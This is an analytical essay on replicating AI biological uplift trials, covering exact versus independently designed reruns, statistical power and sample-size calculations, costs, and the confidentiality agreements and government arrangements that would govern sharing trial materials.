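Psychologists have long argued about which kind of replication should count. Those who favour exact reruns worry that varied designs make it too easy to protect a mistaken idea. In *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, Pashler and Harris challenge the view that conceptual replications (independently designed studies) are common and informative enough to make up for a shortage of exact reruns.

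Testing a finding with a new study design makes selective reporting easier. Researchers can publish a success as further support for the original finding, but blame a failure on the new design and leave it unpublished. The published studies would then look convincing even if the original effect didn't exist. An exact rerun leaves less room for this excuse, since any fault in its design was also in the original.

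This concern applies strongly to confidential uplift trials. A developer could commission three differently designed studies, decide that the two with alarming results used unrealistic tasks, and report only the third. The developer might be right about the tasks, but outsiders couldn't judge that and might not know the other studies existed. So before anyone relies on independently designed studies, someone outside the company needs a list of every trial that began.

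Supporters of varied designs argue that scientists usually care about a general claim rather than one procedure. Repeating a procedure can repeat its errors, as a faulty thermometer can give the same wrong reading a hundred times. Epidemiologists use an approach called triangulation, deliberately combining methods whose likely biases point in different directions so that an error in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

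The psychologist Simone Schnall took a strong version of this position after disputes over attempts to replicate her own work. She argued that a direct replication can help establish whether a method is reliable but provides little evidence about whether the phenomenon exists. The statistician Andrew Gelman called her post unsettling in *Replication controversies* (2014).

Schnall's distinction is sound, but direct replication still matters. If a method gives a different answer each time, its original answer isn't good evidence for the phenomenon. *Many Labs 2* used the original methods and found that many effects were much smaller than first reported. The studies that compared many designs show how much results can depend on the method, even when the samples are large. Exact reruns and independent designs address different weaknesses, so a field that does only one will miss the weaknesses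 the other addresses.

### Which study is wrong?

When two independently designed studies disagree, it's hard to tell which one erred, or whether either did. The variance formula doesn't account for this practical drawback. Earp and Trafimow (2015), in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, stress the role of auxiliary assumptions in interpreting a "failed" replication. Every experiment tests a claim together with the assumptions that the instruments work, the participants understand the instructions and the task measures what it should. A surprising result means that the claim or one of these assumptions is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

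An exact rerun leaves fewer possible explanations for a different result. If a second team follows the Boston protocol with the same model and gets a very different risk ratio, the likely causes are chance, a mistake in one of the laboratories, a difference in participants or an important detail missing from the written protocol. If the team chose its own tasks, graders and type of novice, any of those choices could also explain the difference.

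Under the model, a disagreement between two independently designed studies has to be larger to be surprising than one between two exact reruns. The difference between two exact reruns has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, because the design bias cancels out. For two independent designs, it is √(2(τ² + σ²)). With large trials (σ = 0.2, τ = 0.3), the ratios from two exact reruns should be within a factor of 1.7 of each other 95% of the time. For independent designs, the factor is 2.7.

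If two large trials follow the same protocol and one finds an uplift ratio of 1.0 while the other finds 2.2, the disagreement suggests that something went wrong in at least one of them. A difference of that size is within the normal range for trials with different protocols. Exact reruns are therefore better for detecting problems in a particular trial, although independent designs give a better estimate of the true effect.

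Neither an exact rerun nor an independently designed study is good at detecting mistakes if it is only as large as the Boston trial. The results of two exact reruns of that size could differ by a factor of more than five through chance alone. A second trial that found a ratio of 3 wouldn't contradict the original result of 0.79, and a serious laboratory error could go unnoticed.

Agreement, unlike disagreement, is more informative when the studies have different designs. Two exact reruns that agree may both be wrong for the same reason. Studies whose designs have little in common are less likely to share an error, so their agreement supports the general claim more strongly, though it is still far from proof, as the missile-defence programs demonstrated.

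A compromise is to design a new study but include one task from the first trial, with the same instructions and pass mark. If the two teams get similar results on the shared task but different results on the others, the choice of tasks probably explains the disagreement. If they already disagree on the shared task, they should look for differences in the laboratories, participants or model before arguing about the design. The shared task would need enough successes to be informative. In Boston, cell culture had far more successes than virus production, although its high success rate without AI limits how much uplift it can reveal.

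A partly new design that keeps a common task seems the most sensible choice for the next large uplift trial. A complete rerun would repeat the gaps in the Boston design, and the models it used are already old. A completely new design would leave the reason for any disagreement unclear. Alongside the common task, experienced staff at both sites should perform the same laboratory work as a small exact check. If trained people succeed at one site and fail at the other, the problem isn't the novices or their AI access.

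### Matching the check to the error

The table includes reanalysis of the original records because it is often the cheapest first step. Any new trial listed in the table must be large enough to distinguish the error from chance.

| Possible error | Best check | Why |
|---|---|---|
| By luck, more capable people landed in one arm | Exact rerun or independently designed study | Both use new participants |
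| Someone miscoded the records or made a mistake in the analysis | Reanalysis | A second team can trace the published figure back to the records |
| Contaminated cells, swapped samples or a badly calibrated instrument affected the result | Exact rerun in another laboratory | The staff and equipment change, but the tasks don't |
| The written protocol omits something important | Exact rerun by a team that has only the document | The new team will get stuck or get different results |
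| A team reported the most favourable of several similar trials | Exact rerun | A result that owed its size to luck will usually shrink |
| The tasks, pass marks or choice of participants distorted the uplift | Several independently designed studies | An exact rerun would repeat the same choices |
| Every team made the same wrong assumption | A study designed to drop that assumption | Reanalysis, exact reruns and other new designs can all leave it in place |

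## Sample size, cost and statistical power

Before recruiting for the Boston trial, Active Site calculated that about 75 people per arm would give it 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result if AI helped as much as the team assumed. The team met that target with 153 people, but far fewer finished the tasks than it had expected. As a result, the trial was more likely to miss a near-doubling of the success rate than to detect it.

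### How the plan fell short

For two arms with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value of z_α depends on how strict the significance test is. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 1.645 for a one-sided test at the same level. The value of z_β depends on the desired power, and is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the success rates, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

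Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, using a one-sided test. The sample-size formula gives 72 people per arm, and a slightly more careful version gives 75, the team's figure.

The team based its assumed success rates on pilot simulations of the three core tasks. For people without AI, these rates were 53% in cell culture, 58.5% in cloning and 42% in virus production. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, 13% of people would complete all three. But the team assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production, which raised the figure to 18.8%.

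The assumed success rate for cell culture was close to the actual rate of 55%, but only 18% of the control arm succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Even allowing for that, only one or two people out of 76 would be expected to complete everything at these rates if cloning were unrelated to the other tasks. Five did, so the successes were probably concentrated among a few capable participants, which makes the result depend heavily on which arm they happened to join.

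Hong and colleagues calculated from the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6% that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 means the success rate rises from 6.6% to 12.4%, a factor of 1.9. The 36% figure evidently assumes a one-sided test, since a two-sided test would have had about 23% power.

With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 for a significant result under the team's exact test, a risk ratio of about 2.6. If the true ratio were 1.9, any significant result with that control arm would have exaggerated it.

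### How many people would be enough

The table shows roughly how many people each arm needs for 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Success rate without AI | To detect a 1.4-fold rise | To detect a doubling | To detect a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (all core tasks in Boston) | 1,640 | 320 | 100 |
| 18.8% (the Boston plan) | 480 | 86 | 22 |
| 55.3% (cell culture in Boston) | 68 | Impossible | Impossible |

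For a doubling from 6.6%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 317,

or about 640 people in total, roughly four times as many as in Boston. A one-sided test would need about 250 per arm, but it couldn't show that AI access hindered people. A 1.4-fold rise, close to the pooled estimate from Boston, would take about 3,280 people.

A trial of Boston's size can still detect a very large effect. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a February 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that future trials might find a larger uplift, such as 15 percentage points. Detecting a rise of that size, from 6.6% to 21.6%, would take only about 80 people per arm.

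Showing that a model doesn't help much takes a large trial. Suppose AI has no effect and 6.6% of participants in each arm succeed. A trial would need about 460 people per arm to have an 80% chance that its 95% confidence interval excludes a doubling of the success rate. With a much smaller trial, a developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" even for a model that doubled novices' chances of success. Developers should therefore decide before the trial how large an effect would change their safeguards, and choose a sample size that can detect or exclude that effect.

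Romero-Severson and colleagues, who favour descriptive studies over hypothesis tests, argue that the usual rules about power apply less strictly to such studies. They still prefer large samples, which are more likely to capture important ways that people interact with AI. If one novice in ten makes a particular mistake with a chatbot, there is a 59% chance that nobody in a group of five AI users will make it. With 77 users, the chance is well under 1%. A trial that is too small to measure how much AI helps novices can therefore still be large enough to reveal how they go wrong.

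### Why counting significant results misleads

Suppose two teams run identical trials, each with 36% power, and the effect is real. The chance that both find it is 0.36² ≈ 13%, and the chance that both miss it is 0.64² ≈ 41%. Even if neither team makes a mistake, the most likely outcome is that one result is significant and the other isn't, which has a chance of 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 ≈ 46%.

More trials don't help if people only count how many were significant. The chance that most of the results are significant is 30% with three trials, 25% with five and 17% with eleven. But combining the data from five trials would give nearly 90% power to detect the same effect.

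Two teams should compare their estimates. If 13 of 77 people with AI succeeded in an exact rerun of the Boston trial, compared with 5 of 76 without it, the risk ratio would be 2.57 and the p-value about 0.04. The original trial had a ratio of 0.79 and a p-value of 0.76. If both trials had the same true ratio, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time, so the results could both be consistent with the same true ratio even though they seem to contradict each other. Together, the trials would give a ratio of about 1.68, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.55.

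P-values vary widely between identical trials. *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* notes that researchers often expect a small p-value to recur in a similar study. If a trial only just reaches the 5% cutoff, an identical repeat has about a 50% chance of reaching it, even if the first trial's estimate was exactly right.

Another approach is to ask what a rerun should find if it differs from the original only by chance. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, derive such ranges for several common measures of effect size. For a risk ratio, the approximate range is

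ln(original ratio) ± 1.96 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

converted back from logarithms, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard errors of the two trials. For a rerun the size of the Boston trial, it extends from about 0.13 to 4.8. A rerun with 320 people per arm would narrow it only to about 0.19 to 3.3, because the original trial's uncertainty remains.

*A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* describes how researchers count a replication as successful if its result falls inside this range. If the original trial was small, almost any result would pass, so passing can provide very little evidence about the true effect.

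Even when replications are large, whether a finding counts as replicated depends on the criterion. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, replicated 274 claims from 164 papers, with a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effects. For about 49% of the papers, the new result was significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Across 13 criteria, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure came from combining the original and new evidence, which favours success because the project selected only positive original findings. Teams that plan to check each other's uplift trials should agree on a criterion before any of them sees the new results.

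### Simonsohn's "small telescopes" test

If a second team chooses its sample size by assuming that the first team's estimate is correct, its study may have too little power. Journals prefer significant results, so published estimates tend to be too large. Uri Simonsohn calculates in *The Folly of Powering Replications Based on Observed Effect Size* (2013) that if the original studies had 50% power, replications designed this way for 80% power would actually have about 51%. Vu (2023) likewise shows that the way researchers commonly set power should make replication rates fall short of their target.

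Uplift trials may face less pressure from journals, but selection can happen in other ways. If developers mostly rerun the trials with alarming results, they will tend to pick those in which chance exaggerated the uplift.

Simonsohn's alternative, in *Small telescopes* (2015), concerns what the original study could have detected. In the analogy behind the title, someone claims to have seen a planet through a small telescope, and a larger one shows nothing there. The planet might still exist, but the first sighting wasn't good evidence for it.

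The second team first calculates the effect size that would have given the original study a 33% chance of a significant result. After running its own study, it tests whether its estimate is significantly smaller than that benchmark. If so, any real effect is probably too small for the original study to have detected reliably. If the estimate is neither significantly above zero nor significantly below the benchmark, the new study is uninformative and the team shouldn't call it a failed replication.

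Simonsohn recommends using 2.5 times the original sample, which gives about 80% power to show that the effect is below the benchmark if the true effect is zero. For example, a weapon-planning trial with 10 people per group would have 33% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so that difference would be the benchmark. A rerun would need about 25 people per group, far fewer than a large laboratory trial. Because the conventional calculation can be impractical, *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* offers a version that constructs intervals by repeatedly resampling the data.

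The test is less useful for the main Boston result, because the team didn't claim to have found an effect. Readers may also read too much into a failed replication. If the original trial was tiny, its benchmark will be very large, and a second trial could fall significantly below it without ruling out a dangerous amount of uplift. The test shows whether the first trial was good evidence, but a developer still needs to know whether the remaining possible effect would matter.

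### What a larger trial would cost

The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to Righetti's post for METR. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethics approval and recruit participants. Righetti estimates the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark for AI models, at $0.4 million and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Developers can rerun a benchmark on new models, but he points out that models tend to outperform experts on these tests within months, after which the tests are less useful for ruling out risk.

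Righetti's statement that most of the trial's costs were fixed refers to the small extra cost of giving existing participants another AI model. Adding participants would require more spending on pay, materials and laboratory space, so a rough budget for 640 people depends on how much of the $1.9 million would grow with the number of participants.

| Share of costs that grows with participants | Estimated cost for 640 people |
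|---|---|
| One quarter | $3.4 million |
| Half | $4.9 million |
| All | $7.9 million |

Even the lowest share is optimistic. Hong and colleagues don't give the hourly wage, but at an assumed $20 an hour, paying 153 people for 156 hours each (about $3,100 per person) would alone take up a quarter of the budget. All three estimates are based on the same tasks, wages and eight-week schedule, and exclude the extra cost of keeping a trial confidential. On the same assumptions, a trial of 3,280 people would cost between $12 million and $41 million.

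Governments and large AI companies could afford a trial of 640 people. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the UK had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab also has to support medical research, but even $8 million for uplift trials would be a small part of its budget.

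Righetti considers a shortage of talent the main barrier to running more trials, especially of people who are excellent at operations. The Boston team ran a morning and an afternoon session each day for about 150 people in all. With the same space and staff, a trial of 640 people would take four rounds of eight weeks each. Running all four groups at once would take less time but require three more laboratories and three more experienced teams. Experts would be harder to recruit than novices, and success in novel research is harder to define, so a trial of uplift for experts could cost more per participant.

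### Trials and the pace of model releases

Developers typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the laboratory part of the Boston trial alone took eight weeks. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The paper appeared in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended. By November, Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants. Four consecutive rounds would take at least eight months including analysis, so the model used by the first participants might be out of date before the last ones finished.

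Righetti suggests running in-depth trials about twice a year (possibly more often later) rather than for every new model, and using the results to validate the benchmarks that developers run on each release. If benchmark scores stopped predicting how novices performed in the trials, developers would know to interpret the scores differently.

The plan relies on developers being able to correct a mistake after release. A company that controls access to its model can tighten the safeguards when a trial reveals more uplift than expected, but it can't do this if anyone can download the model's weights. Righetti acknowledges this limit and adds that the plan would also fail if the danger between trials was intolerable. He wants companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they need them.

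Running trials twice a year wouldn't solve the problem of low power. If each trial had only 36% power to detect a near-doubling, there would be a 41% chance that neither trial in a year detected it. Each trial needs to be larger, or the teams need a way to learn more from the same number of people.

### Learning more from each participant

Active Site notes that individual tasks and smaller steps have success rates closer to 50%, which makes differences easier to detect. A team can use this by recording how far each person got, instead of only whether they finished. For such ordered outcomes, a standard formula for the number of people per arm is

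n = 6(z_α + z_β)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σp³)],

where OR is the odds ratio for getting further and each p is the share of people, averaged over the two arms, who stop at a given stage. If people are spread evenly over five stages, detecting an odds ratio of 2 takes about 100 people per arm. With full completion as the only outcome and a control rate of 6.6%, it takes about 400.

The saving from modelling progress by stage depends on AI multiplying the odds of passing each stage by the same factor. In the Boston cloning task, the AI arm was ahead at every stage except the last, so this assumption looks doubtful for the stage that matters most. Using this kind of model, Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task. A team using this method should define the stages before the trial so that it can't later choose the division that produces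 the largest effect.

Easier tasks also raise success rates, but they leave less room for improvement and may omit the difficulties that would stop a real attacker. Hong and colleagues suggest giving participants more time, or running larger pilots to estimate success rates more accurately. A pilot must be fairly large to help with planning. If 3 of 20 people succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate is about 5% to 36%, so a pilot of that size couldn't have distinguished the planned rate in Boston from the actual one.

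Several sites could follow one protocol and combine their results. Four sites with 160 people each would reach the 640 needed to detect a doubling, and each could compare its own AI and control arms before the teams pooled the estimates. For the main analysis, each site would need to share only the number of participants and successes in each arm, which is much less sensitive than transcripts. But pooling wouldn't remove any bias in the shared design, and every site would need competent staff and consistent grading.

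Several AI arms could also share one control arm. Three developers each testing their own model with 320 people per arm would need 1,920 people for separate trials, but only 1,280 with a shared control arm. However, a chance error in the control arm would affect all three comparisons. If its participants happened to be unusually weak, all three models would look more helpful than they were.

Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting people and observe their performance as new models come out. They could reuse control results from earlier months, but only cautiously, because the recruits, laboratory and internet may have changed. Extra controls also don't make up for a small AI arm. With 77 people in the AI arm and a one-sided test, the power to detect a doubling from 6.6% would rise from about 39% with 76 controls to 49% with 380, and to only about 53%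 with an unlimited number.

In a sequential design, a team examines the results at planned points and can stop early if they are clear. Each look requires a stricter test, because four looks at the usual 5% level would give about a 13% chance of a false positive. A common solution is to require a p-value below about 0.018 at each of the four looks, which increases the maximum sample size by about 20%. A trial planned to detect a doubling would then have four rounds of about 190 people. If AI raised success by 15 percentage points, the trial would have about a 75% chance of stopping after the first round. However, trials that stop early tend to overestimate the effect, and changing the AI model between rounds would make results from different rounds harder to combine.

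A team can adjust its sample size without comparing the arms. If the overall completion rate after the first round is far below what the team planned for, it can recruit more people while the analysts still don't know who had AI access. This would have been a sensible precaution in Boston, provided the team had money and staff in reserve.

Running a larger replication after a failed one is less efficient. Simonsohn criticised one such plan on the blog Data Colada. The first replication would have 90% power to detect an effect 75% as large as the original. If its result wasn't significant, a second would have enough participants to detect an effect half as large as the original. Simonsohn calls this noisy and wasteful because both sample sizes depend on an original estimate that may be very inaccurate.

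Bayesian pooling can also make an estimate more precise. Hong and colleagues' model gave a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% credible interval 0.69 to 2.35) for completing the three core tasks. On the log scale, this interval is about half as wide as the one around the original ratio of 0.79. Narrowing an ordinary confidence interval that much would take nearly four times as many people.

The extra precision comes from assuming that AI has related effects on different tasks. If a chatbot explains cell culture well but gives bad advice about cloning, its effect on one task is a poor guide to its effect on the other. The same issue arises when teams pool separate trials. With only two or three trials, the pooled estimate depends heavily on how much the analysts assume the true effect varies between them. The teams should choose their assumptions before they see the results, and report how much the estimate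 changes under reasonable alternatives.

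## Confidentiality agreements between developers, institutes and contractors

Organisations have to share material they normally keep secret to rerun another's trial or pool data from several sites, and each will want a contract first. Since 2024, developers have signed several agreements with governments and with one another. Most cover tests of models, so a team that wanted to repeat a trial on people would have to negotiate much of its agreement from scratch.

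### An imagined rerun

Suppose a developer has run a laboratory trial with 150 novices and reported little uplift. A government institute decides to rerun the trial exactly. It has no suitable laboratory, so it hires a contractor to recruit the participants and supervise their work.

The institute first asks for the threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want to make and which stages they would find difficult. It needs this to judge whether the tasks represent the right problem. The developer usually owns the document and can share it under a nondisclosure agreement. If a government agency supplied the scenario, the developer may have no right to share it, and the institute has to ask the agency. The contractor can run the laboratory without seeing the threat model.

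The contractor needs the tasks, including the instructions, the permitted websites and the rules for helping participants who get stuck. If an outside firm designed the tasks, it may still own them and would have to license their use in the replication. The contractor hasn't signed the agreement between the developer and the institute and isn't bound by it, so the institute has to include the same confidentiality terms in its own contract with the contractor.

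The grading keys, which may also belong to an outside firm, should go only to the graders, because staff who supervise participants could reveal what counts as a pass. The developer also has to share every later change to the keys. For example, the Boston team lowered its pass mark for virus production, and a second team unaware of this change would fail people whom the first team had passed.

The developer can keep the model on its own servers and give participants accounts on the original version with the filters off. The licence has to cover those participants, because a contract that lets government staff test an unfiltered model doesn't necessarily let 75 members of the public use it for eight weeks. The developer's logs would contain every conversation in the AI arm, so its staff could see how the rerun was going before the institute did. To prevent this, the institute could hold the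 logs, or the developer could promise not to read them until the results were final, except in an emergency.

The only participant data an exact rerun needs from the first trial is the number of people in each arm who reached each step, and these counts identify nobody. The contractor collects the rerun's own transcripts, notebooks and samples, so the contract has to settle who owns them and how long the contractor may keep copies. I would give ownership to the institute, because a developer that owned the records could stop a third team from examining them.

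Finally, the institute sends the developer a draft report, and the developer asks the institute to remove anything hazardous or commercially sensitive. They may disagree about what is hazardous, especially if the rerun found more uplift than the original trial, so the agreement has to name someone who will decide.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

Developers already have some guidance on who should see what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information from biological tests into three tiers.

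| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participant profile, models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks | Full threat models, in-depth methods, detailed results, ways of enhancing the model |
| 3 | Only those responsible for the risk or who need the information for a decision | Specific model vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

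The Forum would let developers publish the detailed methods of most public benchmarks, but it says the detailed methods of uplift studies "should remain among trusted networks, or kept private." Trusted networks include government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators.

The guidance allows the imagined rerun. The institute is a government agency and the contractor is arguably a key vendor, so both could receive the full protocol. But the developer could also refuse under the words "or kept private", and the guidance gives a trusted team no right to ask for the protocol. The grading keys may count as private datasets, which the Forum would share only with developers, evaluators or national security bodies that need them for a decision. A second team could argue that it is an evaluator, but the developer would decide whether it qualifies.

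The tiers also don't mention participants' transcripts or laboratory notebooks, the records that let Rodriguez and colleagues find the coding problem in the Boston trial. A developer that followed the guidance closely would still have to decide whether to share them.

A team outside the trusted networks could design its own study from the information in Tier 1 but couldn't rerun the original. It might not be able to tell whether two published results disagree. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) list nine evaluations of how much AI helps people with harmful tasks. They found released data for only one, OpenAI's 2024 study, and no sample size for four. Two of those four are Anthropic's weapon-planning trials. People with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.1 times as high as the control group in one trial, a statistically significant difference, and 1.5 times as high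 in the other, which was not significant.

That is about the closest thing to a repeated trial among published weapon-planning studies. The Future of Life Institute reported that one of Anthropic's trials had groups of 8 to 10 people. With groups that small, chance could easily explain the gap, as could different participants or a change in the tasks or grading. A trusted team with the protocols and individual scores could probably find out which explanation is correct.

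The Forum calls its guidelines preliminary and general, and notes that the tier of several items may depend on the result. Some experts it consulted want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This would help replication teams, because a false claim of that kind is the most dangerous error they could catch. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

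A team can also share more than the guidance suggests, as Hong and colleagues did by publishing much of the Boston trial's detailed method.

### Agreements among developers and with governments

The reporting tiers are advice, but the Forum's members also have a voluntary information-sharing agreement, signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three subjects: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to biological weapons. An uplift trial's results seem to fit under the last.

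The Frontier Model Forum's agreement restricts sharing to member firms. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as of May 2026 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A contractor or government institute can therefore belong to a "trusted network" under the tiers without being a party to the agreement. Members may use what they receive for safety evaluations and for safety research that enables independent evaluations. The Forum gives benchmarks and red-teaming as examples of safety evaluations but doesn't mention human trials. A lawyer could read the research provision as covering a rerun, but I would want that reading confirmed in writing before a trial began.

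The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols in the first year. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier AI companies and is exploring arrangements with governments.

CAISI, the US institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* describes. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

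Some terms of the agreements would suit a replicator well. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, evaluators from across the government may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. But NIST describes only evaluations of models and doesn't mention human trials or outside contractors. An institute could already run a biology benchmark on an unfiltered model, but it would probably need new terms to run a trial in which novices use the same model.

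The UK's AISI also tests models before release and has run its own hands-on studies. The UK government has published memoranda of understanding with several developers, but these are statements of intent and don't set detailed terms for sharing a trial's records.

US policy can also affect AISI's access. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give AISI new models before release, then withdrawn the request. The account comes from one newspaper. If it is right, a British rerun with an unreleased American model could have lost its AI arm halfway through. A rerun of an older trial would be safer, because the request concerned only unreleased models.

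In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, including their abilities in biology. The tests involved no trials with people, but they showed that two governments could examine the same model before its release and compare their findings.

The cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a more promising legal form. US federal laboratories have been able to sign CRADAs with companies since 1986. The agreements can cover research on people, and the National Cancer Institute uses them for clinical trials with drug companies. They can also protect results from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and buildings but can't pay its partner. In the imagined rerun, the institute would therefore need a separate contract to pay for the laboratory work, unless the developer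 paid and so funded a check on itself.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists human uplift studies among the methods that developers can use to evaluate a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that sign agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find any. A benchmark run by an outside firm could satisfy this duty. The code doesn't require anyone to run a trial on people or to let a second team repeat one.

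### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Two promises from September 2026 could widen access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that developers should slow down so that safety work can keep up. It also proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

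The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the evaluators' duties: they would verify that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. The list doesn't include uplift trials, but someone with an employee's access could presumably open a trial's records and trace a published risk ratio back to the individual results, which would be a useful reanalysis. To rerun the trial exactly, the evaluators would also have to take the protocol out of the building and give it to a laboratory.

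In the same month, six companies signed a White House accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls CNA describes concern models that access computer systems in unexpected ways, and have little to do with novices in a laboratory. An auditor might check whether a company ran the trial it claims to have run, but neither account mentions uplift trials or a right to share material with another team.

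The administration also completed a voluntary framework for government testing in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a framework for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't published the text in September.

The table shows how far each arrangement would take the imagined rerun.

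| Arrangement | Does it cover human trials? | Who besides the developer may see the material? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Not named, though results may qualify | Other member firms |
| CAISI agreements | Not mentioned in NIST's announcement | CAISI and evaluators from other US agencies |
| AISI's arrangements | Known mainly for tests of models | AISI; detailed terms not public |
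| US–UK joint tests, 2024 | No | Both institutes |
| CRADA | Yes, if the parties write it in | The federal laboratory and anyone the parties name |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as one optional method | Independent evaluators the developer appoints |
| Embedded evaluators | Not mentioned | The embedded team |
| White House accord | Not mentioned | The external auditor |

### Competition law, clearances, consent and liability

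Competition law limits what rival companies may tell each other. A trial of an unreleased model can reveal the model's capabilities and release date, and regulators may treat it as collusion if competitors exchange such information. The Forum built antitrust safeguards into its information-sharing system for this reason. The law evidently allows some cooperation, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025.

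A government institute doesn't compete with the developer, so it can receive more confidential information, provided it doesn't pass one company's plans to another. The legal risk would be greater if several developers agreed to hold back their models until each had rerun another's trial. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination to slow development are "legally challenging, and will require government support," and this agreement might well be one of them.

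Novices recruited by advertisement don't have security clearances, so their tasks have to be unclassified. The institute can keep a classified threat model to itself and give the contractor ordinary laboratory tasks derived from it. But a contractor who doesn't know why a task matters may change it in a way that makes it no longer relevant to the threat, for example by replacing a slow step with a quicker one, so someone with a clearance has to approve every change. A British institute rerunning an American trial would also need the US government's permission to read the classified parts, even if its staff had British clearances.

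Participants' consent matters most for reanalysis. People who agreed to let one research team read their conversations haven't necessarily agreed to let a rival company or a foreign government read them. Removing names may not be enough, because a person who chats with a model for weeks tends to mention their course, their job or their home town. In a group as small as the ten employees in the Los Alamos pilot, colleagues could probably recognise one another from the conversations. A team planning a new trial can ask for permission in the consent form and describe the kinds of organisations that might see the records. For an older trial, the team may have to contact participants again or share only counts.

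The parties also have to decide who pays if a participant gets hurt, someone steals the login to the unfiltered model, or a contractor's employee copies the tasks. The developer will want compensation for a leak, but US agencies generally can't promise unlimited compensation, because the law forbids them to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. A small contractor couldn't afford unlimited compensation. The parties would probably have to agree on a cap and buy insurance.

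Developers may also worry that sharing will create legal duties. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (bdnews24, 2026) reports that President Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which makes this concern more pressing. A high risk ratio isn't obviously a security incident, but a cautious lawyer might advise against rerunning a study until someone defines the term.

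But a blanket exemption for shared information would let a developer avoid reporting a serious danger by mentioning it to an institute first. The agreement could state that sharing a result doesn't count as an incident, but that the developer must still report anything it would otherwise have to report.

### The right to publish an unwelcome result

Suppose teams rerun one trial from each of ten developers, and three reruns find much more uplift than the originals did. If each developer can veto publication, outsiders may see only the seven confirmations. They would then trust the original trials more than they should, and might have been better informed without the reruns.

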